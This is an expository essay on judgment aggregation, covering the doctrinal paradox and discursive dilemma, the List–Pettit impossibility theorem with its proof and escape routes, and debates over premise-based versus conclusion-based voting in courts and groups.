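# Premise-based and conclusion-based judgment aggregation: the discursive dilemma

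## How two majority votes on the same case can disagree

Judgment aggregation turns the yes-or-no judgments of a group's members into judgments of the group as a whole. Courts with several judges do this, as do promotion committees, expert panels and boards of trustees. Most of them follow the majority, which works well enough for a single question. But when the answers to some questions are reasons for the answer to another, a majority vote on the reasons can support one verdict while a majority vote on the verdict supports the opposite, even though every member has reasoned correctly. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and philosophers call the more general problem the discursive dilemma.

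The standard example is a simplified contract case. A plaintiff sues a defendant before a court of three judges. The defendant is liable, meaning that he owes damages, if and only if there was a valid contract between the two and his behaviour breached it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the judges the following views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
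| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (2–1) |

All three apply the law correctly. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but no breach, and so finds for the defendant. Judge 2 thinks the behaviour would have breached such a contract but that no valid contract existed, and also finds for the defendant. Judge 3 sides with the plaintiff on both points.

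The court now has to make one ruling out of three opinions. If it counts the judges' verdicts, two are against liability and one is for it, so the defendant does not have to pay. But the court could instead use the same opinions to decide each question separately. Judges 1 and 3 say there was a valid contract, and judges 2 and 3 say there was a breach. The court has then found both by majority, so under the law that all three judges accept, the defendant must pay.

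### The terms

A proposition is a statement that someone can accept or reject, such as "the contract was valid". The conclusion is the proposition on which the verdict or action depends, here "the defendant is liable". The premises are the propositions that the group treats as reasons that together settle whether the conclusion holds. In the contract case, the premises are that the contract was valid and that the defendant breached it. The agenda is the set of propositions the group judges, each with its negation. The contract agenda therefore has six members, which are the two premises, the conclusion and their negations.

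A person's judgment set contains the agenda propositions the person accepts. Judge 1's is "valid contract, no breach, not liable". Theorists usually ask that a judgment set be consistent, meaning that its propositions could all be true together, and complete, meaning that it contains either each proposition or its negation. There are eight ways to answer three yes-or-no questions, but only four respect contract law, because a judge can answer the two premises in four ways and the law then fixes the conclusion. The profile is the list of all members' judgment sets in one case, here the first three rows of the table.

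*Introduction to Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) defines two ways to get from individual judgments to a group verdict. In the premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and deduces its conclusion from the results. In the conclusion-based procedure, the group takes one majority vote on the conclusion and forms no judgment on the premises. A court that uses the conclusion-based procedure can say that the defendant is not liable, but it has no collective view on why.

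The bottom row of the table is the result of a third procedure, proposition-wise majority voting, which takes a separate majority vote on each premise and on the conclusion. A court that voted this way would hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. This is one of the four combinations that contract law rules out, and a single judge who signed such an opinion would be contradicting herself.

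### Why it happens

Two of the three judges accept that the contract was valid, and two accept that there was a breach, but only Judge 3 accepts both. A judge votes for liability only if she accepts both premises, so a majority votes against liability. A majority can therefore accept each premise while only a minority accepts both.

With three judges and two premises, the premises can pass while the conclusion fails in only one way, apart from which judge holds which view. Each premise needs at least two yes votes, so there must be at least four in all. For the conclusion to fail, at most one judge can accept both premises. So one judge must accept both, and the other two must accept one each, but not the same one, as in the table.

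When a conclusion requires all of its premises, the two procedures can disagree in only one direction. If a majority accepts both premises, then a majority accepts each of them, so whenever the conclusion-based procedure finds for the plaintiff, the premise-based procedure does too. The premise-based procedure can also find for the plaintiff when the conclusion-based procedure does not, so a plaintiff should prefer it.

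The conflict can be greater in larger groups. Suppose that in a group of n members, a accept the first premise and b accept the second. Then at least a + b − n members accept both, and possibly no more. With three judges and two votes for each premise, the minimum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. In an assembly of 101 where each premise passes by 51 votes to 50, the minimum is again 1, so 100 members could reject a conclusion whose premises the assembly has approved. The conflict cannot arise if more than three quarters of the members accept each of two premises. Fewer than a quarter then reject each premise, so fewer than half reject at least one, and a majority accepts the conclusion.

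With more premises, the premise-based procedure can even commit a group to something that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers in an employee-owned company who are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so every premise passes by two votes to one, although all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

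The reverse can happen when any one reason is enough for the conclusion. One minority can accept the first reason and another the second, so that majorities reject both reasons even though the two minorities together form a majority that accepts the conclusion. The logic is the same, because rejecting "P or Q" means accepting "not P and not Q", so every "or" case is also an "and" case about the opposite verdict.

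### Where the names come from

People noticed the problem several times before it had a name. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traces the general idea to Condorcet. In 1785 Condorcet observed that majority voting on rankings can put A above B, B above C and C above A, and he called the propositions the majority had chosen an "inconsistent system". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* lists a structurally similar problem in Poisson in 1837, and later in the Italian legal theorist Vacca. Grossi's *A Crash Course in Judgment Aggregation* dates Vacca's version to 1921, while Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2018) dates it to 1922.

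The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud went further in 1952. *Guilbaud's 1952 theorem on the logical problem of aggregation* reconstructs his work as a dictatorship result, meaning that the only rules that meet certain conditions leave every decision to one member. Mongin reports that List and Pettit did not know of this result when they wrote. The modern literature started from American courts instead.

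The discussion began with *Unpacking the Court* (1986), in which the law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager complained that legal theory treated judging as something one person does alone, although appeal judges nearly always sit in panels. To explain what panels do, they distinguished judgments from preferences. If one person prefers meat and another prefers fish, neither is wrong. If one thinks meat is healthier and the other thinks fish is, at least one is wrong, and the disagreement gives each a reason to think again. They held that judges mostly express judgments rather than preferences, so a panel is trying to get an answer right, and it makes sense to ask which way of counting votes does that best.

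Kornhauser and Sager described a criminal appeal in which the defendant argues that the police coerced his confession and that the jury was improperly selected. Either ground would be enough to reverse the conviction. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the panel votes ground by ground, each ground loses two to one and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges think the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager called this outcome paradoxical, and it struck them as unfair. They also saw an advantage in it, since a court that insists on agreement about the grounds can more easily treat similar cases alike.

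Mongin insists that the doctrinal paradox "does not belong to this paper at all", and dates it to an article Kornhauser wrote alone in 1992. He is right about the name and the first general definition. But the criminal appeal already has the full structure, as an "or" case, and it seems fair to count it as the first modern example. The contract case came later, in the two professors' joint article of 1993. It is deliberately simplified. According to Mongin, the real cases they studied were too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical, and American contract law is more complicated than the two-part test.

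The political philosopher Philip Pettit supplied the second name, "discursive dilemma", in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001). He chose "discursive" because the problem does not depend on legal doctrine and can affect any group that bases its judgments on reasons. He chose "dilemma" because a group facing the problem must choose between two options with drawbacks, which is not strictly a paradox. He also pointed out that both procedures are familiar from working life. Employees who discuss a proposal and then vote on it are following the conclusion-based procedure. If a chairperson instead calls for a show of hands on each consideration and announces what follows, they are following the premise-based one.

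The conflict can arise even when members vote on the issues at different meetings. List and Pettit describe a political party that decides by majority in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. The earlier decisions now serve as premises, and the majority in September may reject the conclusion that follows from them.

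### Two different problems

It is tempting to treat the two names as synonyms, and many writers do. But the lawyers and the philosophers were asking different questions.

Lawyers ask which vote should count because a court has to rule for one side or the other, and in a paradoxical case the ruling depends on how the judges tally their votes. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, find this unfortunate because courts are supposed to decide cases on their merits, and here an unconsidered choice of voting method determines the ruling. Mongin explains that there is a decent argument for each method. Counting verdicts respects each judge's final view of the case, which she would act on if she sat alone. Counting votes on each issue ensures that the court's ruling rests on legally recognised reasons.

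Pettit asks whether a group can be responsive to its members on every proposition and still hold a consistent set of views. This question doesn't require anyone to say which propositions are premises. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, puts the contract rule itself on the agenda as a fourth proposition, "the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and a breach", which all the judges accept. Proposition-wise majority voting then commits the court to the claims that the contract was valid, there was a breach, the rule holds, and the defendant is not liable. These four claims cannot all be true, but any three of them are consistent.

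On the philosophers' view, the group has more than two ways out. It can keep its premises and reverse the majority on the conclusion, or it can keep the conclusion and give up one of its premises, as people often do when an argument leads to a conclusion they cannot accept. Either way, the group has to overrule a majority of its members on something. List and Pettit describe this as a conflict between individual responsiveness and collective rationality, and they proved that it is not limited to majority voting.

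Mongin thinks that this generality has drawbacks. Judges take contract law as given rather than voting on it, and a legal rule may be closer to a command than to a statement that is true or false. Legal reasoning also relies on the distinction between the issues and the case, which disappears once every proposition has the same standing. This seems a fair objection if the aim is to advise courts. It matters less for a political party or a workplace, where people may well disagree about which claim is the reason and which is the result.

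A group that never has to explain itself can also avoid the philosophical problem by voting only on the conclusion, because it then holds no views on the premises that could contradict the verdict. The dilemma becomes serious for groups that owe someone reasons, such as a committee bound by published criteria or a court that writes opinions. A single careful person can put both reasons and outcomes in rational order. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) argue in *The Many as One* that a group in a paradoxical case can do this for its reasons by voting on them, or for its outcomes by voting on those, but not for both.

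The group has three options. It can follow the majority vote on the conclusion and go without a collective account of its reasons. It can follow the majority votes on the premises, as Pettit recommends, and accept that it will sometimes reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Or it can use some other rule, such as having the judges vote on the method when a paradoxical case comes up, as Kornhauser and Sager proposed.

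## Why no voting rule meets every demand: the List–Pettit theorem

The contract case shows that majority voting on each proposition can leave a court with contradictory findings. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting formula, including a two-thirds threshold, can guarantee a complete and coherent set of group views if it shares three features with majority voting.

Their theorem covers any group of two or more people whose agenda contains two separate propositions P and Q, the compound proposition "P and Q", and its negation "not (P and Q)". In the contract case, P is "the contract was valid", Q is "the defendant breached it", and "P and Q" amounts to liability. List (2009) notes in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that the result also holds if "P or Q" or "if P then Q" replaces "P and Q".

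In the theorem, a rule is any method that takes a profile and returns one judgment set for the group, and that set must be complete, consistent and deductively closed. A set is deductively closed if it contains every agenda proposition that follows from its other members. List and Pettit need this requirement because they call a set consistent as long as it doesn't contain both a proposition and its negation. The court's majority findings of a valid contract, a breach and no liability are consistent in this sense, but they aren't deductively closed, because the contract and the breach together imply liability. A set that is both deductively closed and consistent in List and Pettit's sense is also consistent in the ordinary sense.

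The other three conditions concern the rule itself. Universal domain requires the rule to return a result for every profile in which each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Each of three judges can judge the contract case in four ways that meet these standards, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles, and the rule must return a result for all of them. A rule that works only because the group's members usually think alike does not meet this condition.

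Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if members exchange ballots. It rules out a dictator, a chair with a casting vote, and a panel that counts its commercial lawyer's vote twice on whether a contract was valid.

Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence means that the group's judgment on a proposition may depend only on the votes on that proposition, so the group cannot deduce a verdict from the votes on the premises. Neutrality requires the same function of the votes for every proposition, so the standard of proof cannot differ between propositions. A twelve-member jury that convicts only by unanimous vote and otherwise acquits violates neutrality, because "guilty" needs twelve votes and "not guilty" needs one.

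The theorem is that no rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity and always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment set.

List and Pettit call the three conditions minimal because many rules besides majority voting satisfy them, including unanimity rule and even a perverse rule that accepts whatever a minority supports. They think universal domain is hardly contestable and anonymity is compelling, but they admit that systematicity is more controversial. They defend it on the grounds that a group should treat propositions even-handedly. Mongin rejects this defence. He considers systematicity technically convenient but without normative standing, since it ignores what the propositions are about, including whether they are premises or conclusions. His criticism of systematicity seems right, but it is no objection to the theorem, which leaves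 open which condition a group should give up.

### The proof

The proof first shows that only the number of supporters can matter. Systematicity requires that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which members accept it, in the same way for every proposition. Anonymity requires that it doesn't matter who those members are. So if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither.

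The next step is to find a profile in which this causes trouble. List, who wrote the formal proof, uses the following one:

| Member | P | Q | P and Q | not (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4, 6, 8, … | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5, 7, 9, … | no | no | no | yes |

Every member's judgments are consistent, so universal domain requires the rule to return a result. The first three members are the judges in the contract case, in a different order, and the rest only make the group larger.

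Suppose the number of members, n, is odd. With three members, P, Q and "not (P and Q)" have two supporters each. Every further pair of members adds one supporter to each proposition, so the three propositions have (n + 1)/2 supporters each, and the group must accept all of them or none.

If the group accepts P, Q and "not (P and Q)", then by deductive closure it must also accept "P and Q", so its judgments are inconsistent.

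If the group accepts none of them, it has not accepted "not (P and Q)", so by completeness it must accept "P and Q". P follows from "P and Q", so by deductive closure the group must also accept P, which it has not done.

Both options fail, so no such rule exists for odd groups. Majority voting fails in the first way, and the perverse minority rule fails in the second because it accepts "P and Q" with one supporter out of three while rejecting P, which has two. Unanimity rule is incomplete because it accepts nothing in the table.

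If the number of members is even, "P and Q" and its negation can each have n/2 supporters. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. This part of the proof needs only a tie, and a tie can prevent a decision even when the group faces only one question. List and Pettit point out that the theorem would be unsurprising if it applied only to ties. It is interesting because it also holds when the number of members is odd and no tie can occur.

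In a companion paper, List and Pettit offer an explanation of why the conditions clash. In an imaginary second court, two judges accept that there was a valid contract, that it was breached, and that the law makes a defendant liable in such a case, but deny that the defendant is liable. The third judge accepts the law but denies the contract and the breach, and yet finds the defendant liable. All three judges contradict themselves, but the totals are the same as in the contract case, with two to one for the contract, two to one for the breach, three to none for the law, and two to one against liability. A rule that uses only the totals must therefore give both courts the same answer.

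List and Pettit leave open what to conclude from their theorem. One view is that the conditions are reasonable and the paradox is a real surprise. Another, which the mathematician Donald Saari took about voting on preferences, is that nobody should expect consistent results from a rule that discards all information about whether the voters were consistent. Saari's view seems more convincing here, because the judges' reasoning lies in how their answers fit together, and counting the votes on each question separately loses that information.

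### Six ways out and what they cost

Since the conditions cannot all hold, a group has to give up at least one. List and Pettit consider six ways to do this, three of which relax a condition on the voting rule and three of which relax a requirement on the group's judgments.

A group can do without universal domain if its members' views are similar enough in structure. The members do not have to agree with one another. It is enough that their disagreements all run along one line. A profile is unidimensionally aligned if it is possible to arrange the members from left to right so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side and all those who reject it are on the other. Suppose five judges hear a contract case and vote as follows:

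| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Judge E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid contract? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes (4–1) |
| Breach? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no (3–2) |
| Liable? | yes | yes | no | no | no | no (3–2) |

Judges A and E disagree about everything, but majority voting gives a consistent result, which is Judge C's view. This happens because the supporters of any proposition fill the line from one end, so they are a majority only if they include the middle judge. The majority therefore agrees with the middle judge on every question. Since her views are consistent, the majority's are too. With an even number of members, the group accepts whatever the two middle members both accept.

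The original three judges cannot form such a line. Judge 2 is alone in denying the contract, Judge 1 is alone in denying the breach, and Judge 3 is alone in finding liability. A judge who is alone on a question must be at one end of the line, and only two of the three can be.

List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that on aligned profiles majority voting is the only rule that meets the remaining conditions, except that it leaves ties undecided. Alignment is plausible where members differ mainly on one scale, such as from liberal to conservative, and each proposition has a point on the scale at which support turns into opposition. Majority voting can also be consistent without alignment. In the contract case, it stays consistent as long as no judge thinks there was a valid contract but no breach. However, a group cannot count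 on either condition. Discussion may bring members' views into line, but List and Pettit note doubts about that, and a court still has to decide the cases where it doesn't.

Giving up anonymity, so that members' judgments no longer count equally, is simpler. The group can appoint someone whose judgments become its own, and these will be as coherent as that person is. A milder version gives the appointee power only when a paradox comes up, and lets members appeal if they think the power has been badly used. This version also departs from systematicity. List and Pettit compare it to a company whose directors keep its policies coherent while the shareholders can still revolt.

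If the group gives up systematicity, it can decide some propositions first and deduce the rest. The propositions it decides first must be logically independent, so that no combination of answers to them is contradictory. Otherwise the paradox can return among them. The group also has to agree on which ones come first, and nothing in the logic settles that. In the sequential version that List describes, the group takes propositions in a fixed order and votes on each one unless its earlier decisions have already settled the answer. The court in the contract case could do this in three ways:

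| The court votes on | It then has to conclude | Majority it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| contract and breach | liable | against liability |
| contract and liability | no breach | for breach |
| breach and liability | no valid contract | for a valid contract |

Each order overrules one two-to-one majority, and whoever sets the order chooses which. Some people see this as a defect, while others think it reflects a real difference in status between propositions, like that between a constitution and an ordinary law. Distance-based rules, which choose the consistent judgment set closest to the members' own, need no order but also give up systematicity.

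The group can also give up completeness by accepting a proposition only if it has special support. Unanimity rule satisfies all the other conditions, but it leaves every disputed question open. List and Pettit show that a lower threshold also guarantees consistency if it requires more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the number of propositions up for a vote, counting each proposition and its negation as one. List later reduced k to the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda, which is a set of propositions that cannot all be true but would be consistent if any one of them were dropped. "Valid contract", "breach" and "not liable" form such a set, so a court needs more than two thirds of the votes. The workers deciding about the electrical guard have three premises and a conclusion, so they need more than three quarters.

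If every finding needs the support of more than two thirds of the judges, a court cannot accept a valid contract, a breach and no liability together. Fewer than a third of the judges would reject each finding, so at least one judge would have to accept all three. That is impossible, because every judge is consistent. This threshold is lower than the three quarters that guarantees agreement between the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, because here a finding against liability also needs a supermajority.

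A supermajority rule can leave a group undecided. A court of nine would need seven votes for any finding. Suppose seven judges accept the contract and seven accept the breach, but only five accept both. The court then finds that there was a valid contract and a breach, but reaches no judgment on liability, which has five votes for it and four against. Its judgments are consistent but not deductively closed. It could add the verdict that follows from its findings, but then it would accept liability with five votes while requiring seven for everything else, which gives up systematicity. List suggests that bodies with a strong habit of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, may find supermajority rules acceptable. List and Pettit think that most groups could not accept them, and that a group able to act only on significant agreement would be in "a state of suspended animation".

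The last two possibilities are to give up consistency and let the group accept contradictions, or to give up deductive closure and let it accept premises without accepting the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit reject both because such judgments could not guide action. That seems fair for a court, which has to decide whether the defendant must pay.

### Where the two procedures stand

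The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity. In the contract case, "the contract was valid" and "the defendant is not liable" have two votes each, but the court accepts the first and rejects the second because it decides liability by the votes on other propositions. The procedure still gives a result for every profile and treats the judges alike. If the premises settle every other question on the agenda, it also gives the court a complete and consistent set of judgments.

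The conclusion-based procedure avoids the impossibility result by limiting the agenda to the verdict, where the theorem does not apply. The court then chooses between two options, the case the mathematician Kenneth May studied in 1952. As List and Pettit recall, May proved that majority voting is the only rule for such choices that works for every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds positively to each vote.

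If the premises stay on the agenda, the conclusion-based procedure leaves them undecided, so it is incomplete. It also violates systematicity, because two votes out of three can settle liability but not whether there was a contract.

### Weaker conditions, and dictators

List and Pettit wondered what would happen if they relaxed systematicity and let the group use different functions for different propositions. Whether the impossibility remains depends on how closely the propositions on the agenda are connected.

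Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006 that the theorem's anonymity condition was stronger than necessary. On agendas like List and Pettit's, every rule that satisfies universal domain and systematicity and always yields complete and consistent judgments is a dictatorship. Later theorems replaced systematicity with independence and added unanimity preservation, which requires the group to accept whatever every member accepts. On richly connected agendas, only dictatorships still meet all the conditions. Mongin calls this the canonical theorem and credits it to several teams, above all Klaus Nehring with Clemens Puppe, and Elad Dokow with Ron Holzman.

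An agenda is richly connected, or "path-connected", if a chain of implications leads from any proposition on it to any other, where each step may use other propositions on the agenda as extra premises. For example, "the contract was valid", together with "there was a breach" and the contract rule, implies "the defendant is liable". The canonical theorem also requires a milder technical condition, which most agendas of interest satisfy. Mongin shows that the court's agenda meets both conditions if the judges vote on the contract rule as well as on the contract, the breach and liability.

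The proof in List's review uses winning coalitions and is simpler for this court than in general. By independence, each proposition has its own winning coalitions, which are the sets of members who can make the group accept the proposition when everyone else rejects it. Suppose some coalition wins on "the contract was valid", and all judges accept the breach and the contract rule, but only the coalition accepts the contract. Then only the coalition accepts liability. The court accepts the contract because the coalition wins on it, and it accepts the breach and the rule because everyone does. To be consistent it must accept liability, so the coalition wins on liability too. Chains of such steps connect every proposition to every other, so the same coalitions win on all of them. Neutrality, the part of systematicity that the theorem no longer assumes, therefore follows from the other conditions.

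Now suppose one winning coalition accepts the contract and another accepts the breach. Only judges in both coalitions accept liability. The court has accepted both premises and must accept liability, so the overlap between the two coalitions is also a winning coalition. Repeating this step shrinks the winning coalition to a single judge. As long as the coalition has two or more members, the judges can be divided so that two of those members are on opposite sides. One side must win, because the court always accepts a proposition or its negation, and the overlap between that side and the coalition is a smaller winning coalition. The coalition cannot become empty, because the court would then accept something that every judge rejects. The court therefore always agrees with the one remaining judge.

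The result depends on judges voting on the contract rule itself. Mongin points out that if the law is fixed, accepting that the contract is valid can lead a judge who denies liability to deny the breach, but no denial ever leads to an acceptance. When judges also vote on the rule, a denial can lead to an acceptance. A judge who rejects the rule and thinks the contract invalid must hold the defendant liable, because with no valid contract that is the only way the rule could be false. For a court, then, the theorem relies on profiles in which judges reject a rule of contract law that they all apply in practice.

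The theorem does not apply when the law is fixed, and a rule can then satisfy independence and unanimity preservation without a dictator. Under one such rule, the court finds a valid contract, a breach or liability only if all judges agree, and otherwise finds the opposite. The court's findings are always complete and consistent, and the rule treats all judges alike. But the rule is unattractive because each judge can veto any point the plaintiff needs to prove. In the contract case, the court would find no contract and no breach, although most judges find a contract and most find a breach.

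Unanimity preservation is open to challenge. Mongin proved in 2008 that, on certain agendas, dictatorship follows even if independence applies only to the elementary propositions, those with no "and", "or" or "not" in them. The premise-based procedure, which decides such propositions by separate votes and deduces the rest, avoids dictatorship because it can override a unanimous group, as it does with the three workers who all oppose the sacrifice. Mongin blames this impossibility on unanimity preservation. Each worker opposes the sacrifice for a reason that the other two reject, and Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. His later work with Franz Dietrich builds on this to give premises a formal role of their own.

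Giving up completeness does not help much either if independence and unanimity preservation stay in place. On the same richly connected agendas, a group that needs only consistent and deductively closed judgments must have an oligarchy, a fixed set of members such that the group accepts exactly what all of them accept. If every member must be able to make a difference in at least one profile, the oligarchy must include everyone, so the group accepts only what all its members accept. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) prove a version of this result in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* and apply it to vague words such as "bald" and "heap". They replace voters with different ways of drawing the line between bald and not bald, and the unanimity rule becomes the view that a vague sentence is true only if it is true wherever one draws the line.

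### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known result of this kind in 1951, for preferences rather than judgments. Given three or more options, no rule turns every combination of individual rankings into a group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, ranking each pair of options only by how individuals rank that pair, and avoiding a dictator. List and Pettit show that one can treat a ranking as a set of judgments such as "A is preferable to B". Condorcet's majority cycle then becomes a discursive dilemma. Translating judgments into rankings is harder, because a person's judgment set shows which set they think is correct but not how they would rank the others. In 2004 List and Pettit concluded that neither theorem was a simple corollary of the other. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties does follow from the later canonical theorem, as a special case. Propositions about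 rankings form a richly connected agenda, on which independence is Arrow's condition about pairs and unanimity preservation is his condition about unanimous preferences. Dokow and Holzman have since derived the full version of Arrow's theorem.

### Beyond yes and no

Theorists are still extending these results. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) deals with agendas about what is possible or necessary. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, go beyond yes-or-no questions to estimates. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's estimates are consistent. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros, but 106,000 times 26 million is only 2,756 billion. The averages are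 also inconsistent, with a GDP of about 3,016 billion where the other two imply 3,090 billion.

Dietrich and List prove that this is another general impossibility, which arises whenever three or more quantities constrain one another in this way. Of their six conditions, they consider two most open to question. One is independence, and the other, which averaging violates, is that the group's estimate should not change when another member comes to agree with it. They see no obvious reason why the experts' views on output per worker and employment should be irrelevant to the panel's estimate of GDP. But they also prove that a rule that violates either condition lets some members, in some cases, pull the group's estimate towards their own by misreporting what they think.

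## The case for letting votes on the conclusion decide

People who cannot agree on why to do something can often agree to do it. Defenders of the conclusion-based procedure want groups to act on that agreement, whatever their members' reasons. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List calls the general position the minimal liberal account, on which a group should decide collectively only on actions and policies, and its members should keep their reasons private. Few people hold the position in this pure form, and List treats it as one end of a spectrum. At the other end is the comprehensive deliberative account, on which a group must also decide collectively on the reasons for what it does.

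The minimal liberal thinks that once enough people support a policy, ruling on the reasons for it makes no practical difference. People may never agree on the reasons, and officially choosing among them can alienate supporters of the policy. List gives the example of citizens who agree that human beings have inalienable rights but disagree about where those rights come from. If the state endorsed one theory of their source, it might offend citizens who believe in the rights on other grounds, for no clear gain.

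List took the idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, argued that courts cope with deep moral disagreement by reaching "incompletely theorized agreements". The judges agree on who wins and on a narrow explanation, without agreeing on which general theory of rights or welfare would justify the result. The same thing happens outside courts. Some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because ecosystems depend on those species, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein also quotes Stephen Breyer, who said the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice because it couldn't work out a rational scale of punishments when there were good arguments on every side. Breyer invited doubters to rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and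 compare their lists with their friends'.

Sunstein thinks such agreements suit judges especially well, because judges have many cases and little time, and they have to go on working together. They show one another respect by not attacking a colleague's deepest commitments when the case does not require it.

Sunstein's argument supports conclusion voting less directly than it may seem to. His judges agree on a result and on a low-level reason for it, whereas the two judges who find for the defendant in the contract case share no reason. Sunstein recognised that judges with different rationales might run into voting cycles and strategic behaviour, but set those problems aside in a footnote. His argument gives judges a good reason not to vote on whether contract law rests on efficiency or on the morality of promising, but a much weaker reason not to vote on whether there was a contract.

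People do not always find common ground on the conclusion, either. As Sunstein points out, they may agree on racial equality but disagree about affirmative action, so a vote on what to do divides them. The minimal liberal account therefore needs another argument for cases where a group's members agree on the action, and the best one comes from groups that do so unanimously.

### Overruling everyone

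The three workers who are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution all oppose the idea. List and Pettit give them these views:

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | no (3–0) |

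If the workers vote on the premises, they lose the pay rise they would have kept by voting on the conclusion, and they get a guard that none of them thinks is worth the money. They own the company, so they cannot say they are making this sacrifice for someone else.

List's habitat example runs the other way. A legislature is deciding whether to turn a natural habitat into a national park, and every legislator is in favour. But the legislators also want to declare why the habitat deserves protection, and a majority rejects every wording that anyone proposes. In a simplified version with three possible reasons and three legislators, or three factions of equal size, the votes are:

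| | Scientific reasons? | Religious reasons? | Economic reasons? | Protect the habitat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Legislator 2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Legislator 3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no (2–1) | no (2–1) | no (2–1) | yes (3–0) |

Any one reason would be enough for protection, but each fails by two votes to one. A legislature that followed the premise-based procedure would leave the habitat unprotected, although every member wants to protect it. List also mentions natural beauty, biodiversity, new drugs and the country's reputation as possible reasons. Adding reasons does not help if it only divides the supporters among more of them.

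This can happen only when there are at least three premises. Suppose a conclusion requires every premise and every member opposes it. Each member must then reject at least one premise. If every premise still passes by majority, fewer than half the members reject each one, so the members who reject one of two premises cannot make up the whole group, but with three premises they can, as in the workers' example. With ten premises, a different tenth of the members could reject each one. Nine tenths of the group would then accept each premise while the whole group opposed the conclusion, so even a demanding supermajority rule for premises would not prevent it.

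This is a serious objection to premise voting. When a group overrules some of its members, it can usually point to others who wanted the result, but here nobody did. If the workers ignored their votes on the premises and kept the pay rise, they would all get the decision they voted for.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Defenders of premise voting reply that a unanimous vote deserves less weight when the reasons behind it contradict one another, a problem Mongin calls spurious unanimity. If the workers are equally good judges of the premises, each has some reason to doubt the belief behind his or her own "no", because both colleagues reject that belief.

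List has an example that makes the reply more persuasive. Three judges are trying a defendant who may have committed any of three crimes. Each judge is sure the defendant committed one of them, but each has a different crime in mind. All three think he should go to prison, yet on each charge a majority would acquit him. If the judges send him to prison, they cannot tell him which crime he committed. List thinks this court should vote on the charges, because it owes the defendant a legal justification and because doing so lowers the risk of punishing an innocent person.

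The reply is that the workers, unlike the judges, have to live with the result. Kornhauser and Sager illustrate the underlying point with three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, which Patricia thinks is better at the bistro and Lisa thinks is better at the rib restaurant. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food, but she wants to go to the bistro because it is just around the corner.

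If the friends vote on their reasons, Patricia and Lisa outvote Jane on choosing by quality, and Lisa and Jane outvote Patricia on which restaurant is better. So the friends go to the rib restaurant, although two of the three want to go to the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager say that it would be "bizarre" to deny Jane a vote based on convenience. People have the final say over their own preferences, so a group that is pooling preferences should count what its members want and not ask why. Kornhauser and Sager extend this argument to many decisions by legislatures, such as which projects to fund and how generously.

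The workers' decision falls between the restaurant and the trial. Worker 1 could be wrong about whether the guard works, which is a question of fact. But whether the loss of pay is bearable depends partly on each worker's own household, so worker 3's colleagues cannot settle that by outvoting her. The workers can also learn from one another without voting on the premises. If the others convince worker 1 that the guard works, he can change his vote on the conclusion. If he hears their reasons and still thinks it is useless, it is hard to see why the group should make him pay for it when nobody else wants to buy it either.

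The rejoinder seems right for groups whose members decide for themselves and bear the costs. It has little force for a court, where someone else bears the consequences. The legislators are a mixed case because they choose for citizens who did not vote on the habitat. But nobody has a claim against the legislature like the defendant's claim to know the charge, so the habitat vote looks more like the restaurant choice than the trial.

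### Outcome voting in American courts

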